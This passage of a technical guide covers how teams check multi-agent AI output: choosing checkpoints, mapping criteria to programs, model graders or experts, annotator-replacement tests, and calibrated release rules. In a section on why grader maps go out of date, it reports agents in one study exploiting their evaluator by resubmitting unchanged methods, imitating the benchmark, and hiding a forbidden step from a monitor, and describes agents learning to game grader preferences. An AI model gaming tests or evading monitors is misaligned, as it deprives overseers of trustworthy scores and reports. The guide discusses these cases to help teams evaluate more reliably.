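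Wang and colleagues also tested debate, in which several agents discuss the answer over several rounds. It resisted the planted errors slightly better than Jev with a reviewer, reaching 98.0% in maths and 85.3% in programming, but used more than twice as many tokens. Debate is unusually well suited to resisting an error planted in one agent's work, because the other agents have no reason to believe it. The test doesn't show how debate would handle an error that all the agents would make.

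### Which intermediate results to check

Checking every result takes a lot of computation. In the three multi-agent systems that Wang and colleagues profiled, choosing the next agent and reviewing results already used 32% to 44% of the language models' tokens. A checkpoint is most worthwhile where many later steps depend on the result and checking it takes little computation.

The benefit of checking a result is roughly p × r × n, where n is the number of later results that use it. Suppose the lead agent gives its subagents a definition of the market that is wrong 5% of the time, and 12 later results depend on it. With r = 0.9, checking the definition prevents 0.05 × 0.9 × 12 = 0.54 wrong results on average, if every error spreads to all 12. A finding that only one later result uses might be wrong 20% of the time, but checking it prevents only 0.18 wrong results on average, so the definition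 is the better one to check.

The time each check takes can reverse this order. If an expert needs ten minutes to check the definition and two to check the finding, checking the definition prevents 0.054 wrong results per minute and checking the finding prevents 0.09. The team could then look for a quicker way to check the definition, such as having the lead agent state it in one sentence next to the user's question.

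Good candidates for a check of their own include:

- the lead agent's plan and the definitions in its briefs
- a dataset that several agents will analyse
- a function that many other parts of the code call
- an intermediate theorem on which the rest of a proof depends.

Programs can catch some of these errors with very little computation. *Maat* (2026) proposes fixed checks at handoffs, such as whether a message contains every required field and whether names of people, companies or other entities stay consistent from one agent to the next. If a rule had required every figure to carry its region, year and unit, the subagent would have had to label its market size "Europe", and a program could then have compared that label with the brief. *Maat* matches its checks to several of the 14 failure modes they are meant to catch, but this matching doesn't show how often the checks succeed.

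The check should come before the lead agent merges the results, when the team can still send one wrong figure back to one subagent. After the merge, the team has to find and redo everything that used the figure. Kong and colleagues note that AI research systems often produce plausible results without preserving where the evidence came from. Merging is also the earliest point at which a grader can compare the subagents' assumptions, such as the years, units and definitions they used.

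A separate check adds little when a result is used in only one sentence and the final grader will compare that sentence with its source anyway. A team can leave such results to the final check and spend its time checking the few results that everything else depends on.

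## How to map which criteria need an expert

Once a team has chosen its criteria, it has to decide whether a program, a model grader or an expert should check each one. It can make these assignments by having experts and the automatic grader judge the same sample of outputs, then comparing their verdicts on each criterion.

### The procedure

1. Split the outputs into parts small enough for a single verdict. In a research report these are usually claims of different kinds, such as a figure from a source, a result that the agents calculated, or a conclusion from several findings. List the criteria that apply to each kind.
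2. Give a program every criterion that it can settle completely.
3. Draw a random sample of the system's own recent outputs. A few claims from each of many reports are better than many claims from a few, because one wrong handoff can spoil a dozen claims in the same report.
4. Have at least two experts and the automatic grader judge the sample without seeing one another's verdicts.
5. For each criterion, calculate kappa between the experts, and between the grader and each expert.
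6. Settle the cases on which the experts differ. Then count the grader's false accepts against the settled verdicts and work out what they would cost.

A team can easily assign too many criteria to a program in step 2. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) grades explanations of software failures on six yes-or-no criteria. A model grades the criteria that need judgement, such as whether the explanation identifies the right problem. To check whether the explanation draws on the code, a program counts mentions of line numbers and function names, and two are enough to pass. The researchers call this a lightweight proxy. An explanation that cites two irrelevant lines would also pass. Single models wrote these explanations, but a report from several agents that cites irrelevant lines would pass the same way. A team that uses such a count still needs a model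 or an expert to judge whether the cited lines matter.

Step 5 compares the grader with individual experts because a majority vote or a settled verdict would be an easier target.

### Four criteria for a research report

Suppose a multi-agent system writes market reports, and its developers map four criteria, using 100 items for each of the last three. All figures in this example are invented.

| Criterion | Kappa between experts | Kappa between grader and experts | Verdict |
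|---|---|---|---|
| The cited source exists | not needed | not needed | program check |
| The source supports the claim | 0.78 | 0.75 | model grader with audits |
| The interpretation follows from the findings | 0.70 | 0.35 | expert |
| The finding is important | 0.25 | not useful | redefine, or ask a panel |

A program can check whether a source exists by fetching the page or looking up the title in a database. A person may have to look at the few sources it can't find.

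The model grader agrees with the experts on whether the source supports a claim almost as well as the experts agree with each other. But a sample of 100 claims is too small to be sure of this. If about a fifth of the claims are unsupported, a standard 95% interval around the agreement score of 0.75 runs from roughly 0.58 to 0.92, so the grader could be clearly worse than an expert. The team can use the grader for this criterion if experts keep checking a random sample of the claims it passes.

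The gap on interpretation is far too large to be sampling error. The experts agree with each other at 0.70, so they are judging something definite, and the grader mostly fails to detect it. The team could rewrite the criterion with the experts' help and map it again. Until the grader does better, an expert has to judge the interpretations.

The experts barely share a standard for importance, so a grader has little to match. They may have different readers in mind. The team could instead ask them whether the finding would change the decision the client needs the report for, then measure agreement again. If agreement stays low because the experts legitimately value different things, the team can average the ratings of a panel. If we treat kappa roughly like a correlation, and individual experts agree with each other at 0.25, the average of five experts would correlate with the average of another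 five at about 0.63.

### What a missed fault costs

The team also counts the grader's false accepts. In the sample, the grader passed 3 of the 20 unsupported claims and 17 of the 30 interpretations that didn't follow. At the sample's rates of false accepts, 1,000 claims would contain 30 and 1,000 interpretations would contain 170.

Suppose each false accept takes an hour to correct later, and an expert catches every error, taking three minutes to check a claim and six to check an interpretation.

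| | Expert time to check all 1,000 | Correction time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Source supports the claim | 50 hours | 30 hours |
| Interpretation follows | 100 hours | 170 hours |

Full expert review is worth the time for interpretations but not for sourced claims. It becomes worthwhile for sourced claims too once an unsupported claim does more harm than losing an hour and 40 minutes, which it easily could if a client invests based on it. A team that writes reports for hospitals could therefore have the same kappas and still send both criteria to an expert.

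With 3 misses in 20 unsupported claims, the grader's true miss rate is also very uncertain and could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. At the upper end, expert review of every claim would be worth the time even at an hour per error. The most efficient way to narrow the range is to collect more unsupported claims, since accepting any of the 80 good ones can't be a false accept.

### The alternative annotator test

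A team needs a rule for gaps between 0.03, which looks small, and 0.35, which looks large. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes one, a test of whether using the model is about as good as recruiting another person. The test needs at least three people who have graded the same items, and the paper recommends 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one expert at a time. For each item, it works out how many of the remaining experts gave the same verdict as the model, and how many gave the same verdict as the expert left out. This produces two shares:

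- ρ_model is the share of items on which the model matches the remaining experts at least as well as the left-out expert does.
- ρ_expert is the share of items on which the left-out expert matches them at least as well as the model does.

Ties count towards both. The model wins against that expert if the data show, at the usual level of statistical significance, that

ρ_model > ρ_expert − ε

The allowance ε reflects the fact that a model costs less than a person. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 when the human graders are crowd workers, 0.15 for trained graders and 0.2 for experts. After a correction for running several tests, the winning rate is

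ω = number of experts the model wins against / number of experts

If ω is at least 0.5, the team can use the model in place of a person.

In another invented case, three experts grade 100 claims. On 78 of them, the model and expert A match the other two equally well. The model matches better on 10 and A on 12, so ρ_model is 0.88 and ρ_expert is 0.90. The differences between them on individual claims have a standard deviation of 0.47, which gives

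t = ((0.90 − 0.88) − 0.20) / (0.47 / √100) ≈ −3.8

That is well beyond chance, so the model wins against A, although A was slightly closer to the other experts. If the model also wins against B but not against C, ω is 0.67 and the model passes.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with models from 2024, such as GPT-4o. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. But results differed between criteria within a dataset. In images of skin lesions, every model passed on colour, such as whether the lesion had a bluish glow, but the models did poorly on shape, such as whether its border was irregular. Newer models may have closed that gap, but a model that passes overall could still do poorly on some criteria.

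Passing the test is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The test is most lenient when the human graders are experts, because they get the largest ε, and a larger ε makes the test easier to pass. Rare faults make the problem worse. Suppose 5 of 100 reports contain a serious fault and all three experts find every one. A grader that passes everything matches the experts on the other 95, so ρ_model is 0.95 and ρ_expert is 1. The difference of 0.05 is well within the allowance of 0.2, so this useless grader wins against all three experts. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for unbalanced verdicts, which a team looking for rare faults should use.

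*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the test, handles this case better. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human verdicts each and replaces one of the three with the model's. It compares agreement before and after the replacement using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of graders. The model passes if the data show that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%. In the example of the rare fault, replacing one expert with the grader that passes everything would cut agreement from 1 to about 0.48, so that grader would clearly fail. The experts don't all have to grade the same items, so the test suits a team that divides the work among its experts.

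Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, sound and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings, or 95 with the best prompt for each. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none passed on a dataset about persuasion, so the task mattered more than the choice of model. The study did not cover multi-agent output, but the test uses only the verdicts, so it works for any output.

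A pass is nearly meaningless when the experts rarely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise testing only where agreement is at least 0.2. Our invented criterion, "importance", would only just qualify, with agreement of 0.25. A pass on it would mean that the model is about as inconsistent as the experts.

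### Human-written and AI-written legal solutions

A grader that passes on one kind of text can fail on another. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German law, tested graders on 45 solutions to exam cases. People wrote 15 alone and 15 with AI help, and models wrote the other 15. Each solution got three blind reviews from a pool of five reviewers. GPT-5.4-mini graded the same solutions with the same scoring guide and a reference solution.

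GPT-5.4-mini won against three of the five reviewers on the 30 human solutions, so ω was 0.60 and it passed. It won against none on the 15 AI-written solutions, so ω was 0.00. Kappa on whether a solution deserved a pass mark also fell, from 0.60 to 0.40. Nagl and colleagues gave the same task to five other models, of which only Claude Opus 4.7 passed on the human solutions and none passed on the AI-written ones.

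The test had little chance of finding a win on the AI-written solutions, because each reviewer had graded only 7 to 11 of them. For the reviewer with seven, even a grader that came closer to the other reviewers every time would get a p-value no lower than 1/128, or about 0.008. After the correction for five tests, that isn't enough to count as a win on its own. The small samples don't fully explain the result, though. Compared with another reviewer, GPT-5.4-mini matched the remaining reviewers at least as well on only 1 of 11 solutions.

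The pass is no more secure. When Nagl and colleagues left out two human solutions that Opus 4.7 had failed to score, GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate (ω) rose from 0.60 to 0.80. With five reviewers, one changed verdict moves ω by 0.2. They call the pass a promising direction, not an established result.

The model agreed least with the reviewers on formal correctness and terminology, where one might expect it to be most reliable. It agreed more on whether the solution reached the right result, though that correlation dropped from 0.76 on human solutions to 0.62 on AI-written ones.

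Each AI-written solution came from a single model without tools, so the figures don't carry over to a multi-agent system. A team still needs to test its grader on the kind of text it will grade, which means the system's output rather than old reports by human analysts.

### Kosmos, a partly measured map

Edison Scientific's Kosmos is a multi-agent system for scientific research. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective. In each cycle, it runs up to ten tasks, split between agents that analyse data and agents that search the literature, and collects their findings in a shared record. After up to 12 hours, it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either code or a publication.

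In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to mark each of 102 statements from three reports as supported or refuted. The experts couldn't see the code or papers behind a statement, so they had to repeat the analysis or search the literature themselves. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
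| Data analysis | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Interpretation, combining the two | 57.9% (11 of 19) |
| All | 79.4% (81 of 102) |

Interpretations made up fewer than a fifth of the statements but 8 of the 21 errors. In one published case study, for example, Kosmos reanalysed chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice, and its estimates for the 15 most affected substances matched the original researchers' almost perfectly. It then ruled out one way the brain could have produced more of certain substances. The data couldn't support this interpretation because they recorded how much of each substance was present, not how fast the brain was making it. A program that compared the numbers would have missed this error.

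With only 19 interpretations, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Even that range assumes that the errors are independent, but statements from only three reports may share errors. A "refuted" mark may also mean that the expert chose a different but equally defensible analysis.

The Kosmos table shows where the agents go wrong, but a map also needs to show whether a model grader would catch those errors. A model grading the same 102 statements might catch most of the faulty interpretations or hardly any. For a team with a similar system, the 57.9% figure for interpretation is a good reason to map that criterion first.

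### Measurable and conceptual safety research

A program can largely grade some AI safety research, but only people can judge other parts of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents work that a program could largely grade. They chose ten faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving up a true answer to agree with the user), and public benchmarks that measure them.

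For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel and shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard. An agent would propose a training method, apply it to a small model for about half an hour and submit the trained model to a separate evaluator. On each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

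It then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which gives a low score to a method that neglects any one of them. For example, a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 0.60 but a geometric mean of 0. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

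Almost none of this grading needed an expert, though a model did the scoring on some benchmarks. Chen and colleagues contrast such work with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily judge) and finding out what a model knows but doesn't report. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that an automated researcher can be dangerous on such tasks because flawed human judgement lets its errors pass.

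In his essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction between empirical and conceptual research. He considers conceptual research harder to evaluate because people have to judge the arguments without much help from experiments or formal proofs.

Suppose several agents write a paper arguing that a certain way of supervising AI will fail once the AI is more capable than its supervisors. A program can check that the references exist, and a model grader can probably check that the paper describes the cited work correctly. Experts need to judge whether the argument holds, and they may well disagree. Even high agreement wouldn't show that they are right, since two experts from the same school of thought can share a mistake. For conceptual criteria like this one, a team should choose experts known to hold different views.

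The measurable project also depends on conceptual judgements. Someone had to decide that a benchmark measures deception, and no score on that benchmark can confirm that the decision was right. The team needs an expert to make that decision, but only once per benchmark, much as a mathematician has to check a formal statement only once.

### Why a map goes out of date

Experts change their criteria as they grade. Pasquali (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI & Agentic Systems*, traces this observation to a 2024 paper, *Who Validates the Validators?* In it, Shankar and colleagues found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but that grading leads them to new criteria, some of which they couldn't have thought of beforehand. For instance, an expert judging whether sources support claims may find a figure that appears only in a company's press release and decide that this doesn't count as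 support. The expert then grades later outputs by a different standard from earlier ones.

A pilot round deals with much of this. The experts grade perhaps 30 outputs and reword the criteria until they are satisfied. The team then draws a new sample for the mapping. Pasquali, an engineer at the software company Orq.ai, recommends a similar split for the grader, with one set of outputs for improving its prompt and an untouched set for testing it.

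A new model behind the agents may make fewer careless mistakes and more plausible ones, in which case the grader's old detection rate no longer applies. The grader can also change even if no one on the team edits it. Nagl and colleagues note that the model names they used for their graders have no fixed version number, so they could identify a version only by name and run date.

A grader's mistakes can do the most damage when a team trains agents on its scores or uses them to choose between outputs, because both practices favour whatever the grader rewards, even when the reward is a mistake. For example, if the grader gives higher scores when every claim has a quotation next to it, the agents may learn to add quotations that have little to do with the claims.

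This can happen without any training. The grader in the invented example missed 15% of unsupported claims. Suppose a developer puts the grader inside the system, and the agents rewrite a rejected claim until it passes, up to a total of five versions. Some claims have no good source, so every version is unsupported. If each version has an independent 15% chance of passing, the chance that one passes is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. The false accept rate on these claims has almost quadrupled, even though the grader is no worse than before.

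Chen and colleagues found agents exploiting their evaluator even though a monitor read the code before each run. The researchers excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating, which counts only the cheating they detected. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the monitor.

Selecting the best result also inflates scores, even when nothing cheats. The agents' best result for a fault was the highest of roughly 150, which Chen and colleagues point out biases it upwards. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would on average look more than 5 points better than it was. The researchers therefore ran a separate behavioural audit and did not use its results to select anything. A team can protect its map in the same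 way by keeping some criteria or a second grader where the agents can't access them.

### When to repeat the mapping

Not every change requires a new map. The necessary work depends on what has changed:

- If the grader's model or prompt changes, the team can run the new grader on the stored sample and compare it with the old expert verdicts, which takes no expert time.
- If the agents' model, prompts or tools change, or users begin to ask a different kind of question, the stored sample no longer represents the system and experts have to grade a new one.
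- If the team begins to train agents, select outputs or request revisions on a grader's score, experts should grade a new sample soon afterwards and again at intervals, because the agents may go on adapting.
- If the experts reword a criterion, they need to regrade the sample on that criterion only.

Running the grader on the stored sample every month also helps, because a provider can update a model without notice. Small shifts in the scores mean little; for example, GPT-5.4-mini's scores for the same German exam solution typically varied by about 3.5 points out of 100 between runs.

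Audits can reveal unannounced changes. In the invented example, the grader passed 80 of 100 claims, and 3 of those 80 (just under 4%) were unsupported. At that rate, experts who check 50 passed claims a month should find about two unsupported ones. They would find six or more by chance in only about 1% of months, so a month with six or more is a good reason to map that criterion again.

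## Releasing outputs without review at a set error rate

A map of criteria shows what a model grader can judge in general, but a team still needs a release rule to decide what to do with each finished output. The rule usually releases outputs that reach a threshold score and escalates the rest. Many systems let the agents revise a rejected output, so the rule must also limit how many attempts they get before an expert takes over.

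A rule's automation rate is the share of all tasks that it releases without review. Its released error rate is the share of those releases that an expert would have rejected. If a rule releases 400 of 1,000 reports and an expert would have rejected 12 of the 400, its automation rate is 40% and its released error rate is 3%. The aim is to automate as much as possible while keeping the released error rate below a limit, such as 5%.

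### Why the grader's confidence can't set the threshold

A team that sets the threshold at 0.95 without asking an expert may exceed a 5% error limit, because a grader's reported confidence can be too high. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, prompted a grader for its confidence that an answer about a financial report was correct. On difficult questions, 12% of the first answers that scored at least 0.95 were wrong.

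In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found similar overconfidence in models that choose the better of two texts. For chatbot replies, the probability that GPT-4-turbo assigned to its choice differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. The researchers also set the threshold equal to the agreement they wanted, 90% for summaries and 85% for chatbot conversations. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, agreement reached the target 42% of the time for summaries and 0.1% of the time for conversations.

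A grader that is accurate overall can still pass many wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models that check their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a mistaken verdict were about 56 times as high when the answer was wrong as when it was right. At that ratio, a model that rejected 1% of the right answers would pass roughly 36% of the wrong ones.

Asking the grader again doesn't solve this because repeated verdicts on the same answer are not independent, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out. If a wrong answer is so plausible that the grader passes it in 70% of calls, a majority vote over five calls passes it 84% of the time. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) also warns that a model's repeated agreement with itself is no reason to trust it.

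### Why more attempts can raise the error rate

Extra attempts let a system finish tasks it failed the first time, but they also give wrong answers more chances to pass. Suppose a grader passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. On an easy task, where 80 of 100 attempts are right, an average of one of the 20 wrong attempts also passes, so about 1% of the passes are errors. On a hard task, where 10 of 100 attempts are right, an average of 4.5 of the 90 wrong attempts pass, so 31% of the passes are errors. Easy tasks mostly pass at the first attempt, so later passes come disproportionately from hard tasks.

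Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured this effect in a single model's solutions to maths problems. The program check compared only the final answer with the correct one, so some solutions passed despite faulty reasoning. Three mathematicians with PhDs graded 300 passing solutions without knowing how many attempts each problem had taken. They rejected 28% of solutions to problems that took one or two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. Two model graders rejected only 13% and 24% of the solutions in that last group, so a team relying on them would have underestimated the error rate.

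Allowing more attempts can raise or lower the released error rate. On Cho and Sun's difficult questions, with a threshold of 0.90, a second attempt raised automation from 32% to 63% and the released error rate from 13.5% to 14.4%. With a threshold of 1.00, the grader's maximum score, allowing ten attempts instead of one lowered the error rate from 6.3% to 1.5%. Only 2 of the 238 answers that first scored 1.00 on a later attempt were wrong. The effect depends on whether the additional releases are wrong more often than the earlier ones, which a team can find out only by having someone grade them.

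### Cho and Sun's method

Cho and Sun therefore use expert grades to choose the threshold and the number of attempts together. They treat the agents and the grader as a black box, so the method would also work for a multi-agent system that produces a score for each finished output.

1. The team lists the candidate rules. Each combines a threshold with a maximum number of attempts, so five thresholds and up to ten attempts give 50 rules. The team also fixes the error limit, the confidence level and the number of expert grades.
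2. For each pilot task, a program picks one of the thresholds at random. The system works on the task until an answer reaches that threshold or the attempts run out.
3. If an answer reaches the threshold, an expert grades it as acceptable or not. If none does, the expert has nothing to grade, but the task still counts when the team estimates how much each rule would automate.
4. The pilot ends when the experts have given the planned number of grades, whatever the results. A team that stopped as soon as the results looked good would invalidate the test.
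5. For each rule, the team calculates how likely such a low number of errors would be if the rule's true error rate were exactly at the limit. It approves the rule if this probability is small enough, after a correction for testing many rules.
6. From the approved rules, the team uses the one with the highest estimated automation rate. If it has approved none, every task goes to an expert.

The experts grade exactly the answers that the rules would release. If an answer first reaches the threshold on the third attempt, every rule that has that threshold and allows at least three attempts would release it, so a single grade counts towards all of those rules. The grade doesn't count towards rules with other thresholds, because they might have released a different answer to the same task.

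### How many error-free grades a rule needs

Step 5 uses the binomial distribution. If the experts have graded R answers that a rule would release and found B errors, then for a 5% limit

p = the probability of B or fewer errors in R independent answers, each with a 5% chance of being wrong

With no errors in R grades, p is 0.95ᴿ. For 95% confidence, a single rule fixed in advance needs p to be at most 0.05. That requires 59 error-free grades, since 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.049.

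Testing 50 rules would give an unsafe rule many chances to pass by luck. Cho and Sun use a correction called weighted Holm, which divides the allowed 5% chance of passing any unsafe rule among the 50. A third of it goes to the five rules, one per threshold, that use the full number of attempts, because these automate the most at each threshold. The other 45 share the rest. Each of the five gets a fifteenth of 0.05, or 0.0033. Since 0.95¹¹² is 0.0032, each needs 112 error-free grades to pass.

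| Rule | p must be at most | Grades needed with no error | With one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, fixed in advance | 0.05 | 59 | 93 |
| One of 50, using all ten attempts | 0.0033 | 112 | 155 |
| One of 50, using fewer attempts | 0.00074 | 141 | 187 |

The last two rows show the strictest case, because whenever the procedure approves a rule, it redistributes that rule's share among the rules it hasn't tested yet.

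These counts include only answers that the rule would release. If all five thresholds release about the same number of answers, each gets a fifth of the grades, so the experts have to give about 560 grades for one threshold to have 112. Even a good rule is also unlikely to have no errors. A rule with a true error rate of 2% has a 30% chance of having no errors in 59 grades and a 10% chance of having none in 112.

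The number of expert grades needed grows quickly as a rule's true error rate approaches the limit. Cho and Sun simulated systems with a 10% error limit and counted the grades needed for a 90% chance of selecting a rule that automates 90% of tasks. A system with a true error rate of 5% needed 600 grades, and one with 9% needed 16,300. Cho and Sun also prove that, in the worst case, running the AI more often or choosing more cleverly what to grade cannot prevent this growth, because only expert grades show whether an answer is good.

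### Results on financial questions

Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports. GPT-5.4-mini wrote each answer, and GPT-6 Luna, a stronger model, scored it and gave feedback for up to ten rounds. The two models pass work back and forth like a small multi-agent system, but both received the relevant report in full and had no tools. The automation rates therefore don't carry over to agents that search for their own sources.

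Revision raised the share of correct answers from 54% in the first round to 89% in the tenth, but releasing every answer after ten rounds would still have meant an error rate of 11%. The researchers set the limit at 5% and the confidence level at 90%, lower than in the calculations above, and considered three thresholds. They repeated the calibration 30 times for each number of expert grades and tested the chosen rules on the same 1,000 held-out questions. For comparison, they tried simple rules that released an answer after several high scores in a row and needed no expert grades.

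| Rule | Expert grades | Automated | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun's method | 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| Cho and Sun's method | 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| Cho and Sun's method | 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Three scores of at least 0.90 in a row | 0 | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Five scores of at least 0.95 in a row | 0 | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| Three scores of 1.00 in a row | 0 | 1.30% | 0.00% |

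All four simple rules with a threshold below 1.00 exceeded the 5% limit. The two rules that required repeated perfect scores stayed within it but automated at most 1.30% of the questions.

The rise from 2.50% to 24.17% mostly reflects how often the method found enough evidence to approve a rule. It approved one in only 3 of the 30 repetitions with 1,000 grades, and in 29 or 30 with 5,000. It nearly always chose the same rule, which releases the first answer to score 1.00 within ten attempts and automates 25% of the held-out questions. A team could have guessed this rule without any expert grades, though it would have had no evidence that the rule was safe. The comparison would have been fairer if it had included that guess.

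The 1.20% error rate is also less certain than its stability in the table suggests. It comes from 3 errors in 250 released answers, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 3.5%. Repeating the calibration doesn't narrow this interval, because every repeat used the same test questions.

The correct answers came from the benchmark, an updated grading program and a review by another AI model. A researcher settled the ambiguous cases, and no financial experts graded the answers. The review changed 45,275 verdicts from "wrong" to "right" and only 190 from "right" to "wrong". If it examined the rejected answers more thoroughly than the accepted ones, it could have missed some errors among the released answers. The researchers also dropped 377 questions that had no reliable answer, but a system in daily use will get such questions.

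On the 1,676 hardest questions, the method approved no release rule at the 5% limit, even with 800 grades. The rule that requires a score of 1.00 had an error rate of 1.48% in the calibration data, but it released too few answers to confirm that it met the limit. At a 10% limit, the method approved this rule in 22 of 30 repetitions and released an average of 10.63% of answers without review.

Whether 5,000 grades are worth collecting depends on how many tasks will follow. If 25% of outputs are released without review, a team has to process 20,000 more tasks to save 5,000 reviews. The pilot adds much less work if it uses real tasks whose outputs an expert would have reviewed anyway.

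### Guarantees of agreement with people

The method in *Trust or Escalate* passes difficult cases from cheaper to stronger graders. Mistral-7B, a small model, first chooses the better of two texts. If its confidence is below a calibrated threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5, and if that model isn't confident enough either, to GPT-4-turbo. If none of the three is confident enough, the method gives no verdict, and a team could send the case to an expert.

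Jung and colleagues estimate a grader's confidence by having it imitate five people, showing it a few example choices for each, and measuring how much the five imitations agree. They then calibrate the thresholds on about 500 human choices, starting with the strictest and lowering it step by step until the data no longer show, with 90% confidence, that the grader agrees with people often enough. Because the order is fixed and the procedure stops at the first failure, every test can use the full 10% error allowance, whereas Cho and Sun have to divide theirs among their tests. The approach works best when stricter thresholds are safer, which isn't always true once the agents can revise their answers.

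On chatbot conversations, the method met a target of 85% agreement in 91% of the 1,000 random splits. It gave a verdict on 63% of the cases, and GPT-4-turbo decided only 17.5% of those. When GPT-4-turbo graded alone, a threshold that just met the target in the calibration sample, with no margin for chance, met it in only 54% of the splits. With a target of 80%, one version of the method gave a verdict on 78% of the cases, at about a fifth of the cost of using GPT-4 on all of them.

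All three graders are now old, but the calibration works with any model. It guarantees agreement with the choice most people make, so on a criterion that most people judge badly, a grader can meet the target by making the same mistakes. Cho and Sun's guarantee has the same limit because it depends on whoever supplies the grades. The graders in *Trust or Escalate* compare two texts, so a team would have to recalibrate the method to judge whether a single report is fit for release.

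Some guarantees are even less informative about correctness. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Karnam and Joshi, 2026) uses three agents in a chain to screen texts for signs of self-harm. Each agent calls its model repeatedly until one label clearly leads. If none does, it passes the text to the next agent, and a clinician gets the texts that all three pass on. The method guarantees, with high probability, that an agent won't settle on any label but the one it would give most often. That label may be wrong, and an agent that misreads a text the same way every time will look perfectly reliable. On 161 examples, the method wrongly flagged 9.5% of the safe texts, compared with 15.9% for a single agent, but it missed about as many dangerous texts as the single agent did.

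### What a multi-agent system can break

Cho and Sun's guarantee depends on three assumptions: the tasks are independent of one another, the system doesn't change after the pilot, and future tasks resemble the pilot tasks.

Only the tasks need to be independent of one another. Agents working on the same task can share findings, respond to feedback and copy one another's mistakes, because the expert grades only the final result. A related method in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) also allows any dependence within a run but requires the runs to be independent.

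A team can lose this independence by counting claims instead of reports. Suppose it grades 60 claims from 12 reports, and the claims in each report are either all correct or all wrong because they depend on the same handoff. The 60 grades contain only 12 independent results. A system that got 5% of its reports wrong would have a 54% chance of showing no errors, instead of the 5% chance that the test assumes. The team should therefore count each report as one result. Memory that agents keep between tasks causes a similar problem, since one false entry can cause errors in many reports.

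Multi-agent systems most easily break the assumption that nothing changes after the pilot. A system with a lead agent, several kinds of subagent, a citation agent and a grader has many models, prompts and tools that someone might update. If it has six such parts and each has an independent 10% chance of changing in a given month, the system stays the same in only 53% of months. Agents that store lessons from earlier tasks or revise their own workflow change even if no one updates them. A team can freeze the agents' memory and model versions during the pilot and afterwards, but it can't freeze the web pages the agents search.

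In any system, future tasks can differ from the pilot tasks. In an invented example, 80% of the released reports are on familiar topics and 2% of those contain errors, while 20% are on unfamiliar topics and 12% of those contain errors. The average error rate is 4%, which is within the limit. If users' questions change so that half of the released reports are on unfamiliar topics, the average rises to 7%, although the system is no worse on either kind of topic. Jung and colleagues tested one kind of shift by calibrating on texts from some chatbots and grading texts from others. Their method still met its target more than 90% of the time, but they didn't test a change in the kind of question.

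### Rare and costly errors

A limit on the average error rate counts every error equally. A 5% limit allows 500 bad reports in 10,000 releases, whether they contain a wrong date or advice that bankrupts a client. The limit also allows errors to concentrate in one kind of task. If 90% of the releases are routine and have an error rate of 1%, the other 10% can have an error rate of 40% and the average will still be 4.9%.

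A rare fault may not appear in the pilot. A team can set a separate, lower limit for dangerous errors, but this takes many more grades. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of releases contain such an error, experts would have to grade 2,995 releases and find none. Few teams can grade that many, so it is usually more practical to exclude the riskiest outputs from automatic release. For example, a medical team could have an expert review every report that recommends a dose, whatever its score.

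## Choosing which outputs experts review first

A release rule can escalate more outputs than the experts have time to read. If a system writes 1,000 reports a week and the rule releases 400 of them, the other 600 need 300 hours of review at half an hour each. A team with 40 expert hours can review only 80, so it has to choose which ones.

### Twice the output, too few reviewers

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged, using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) covers 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer's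 load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human-written review comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

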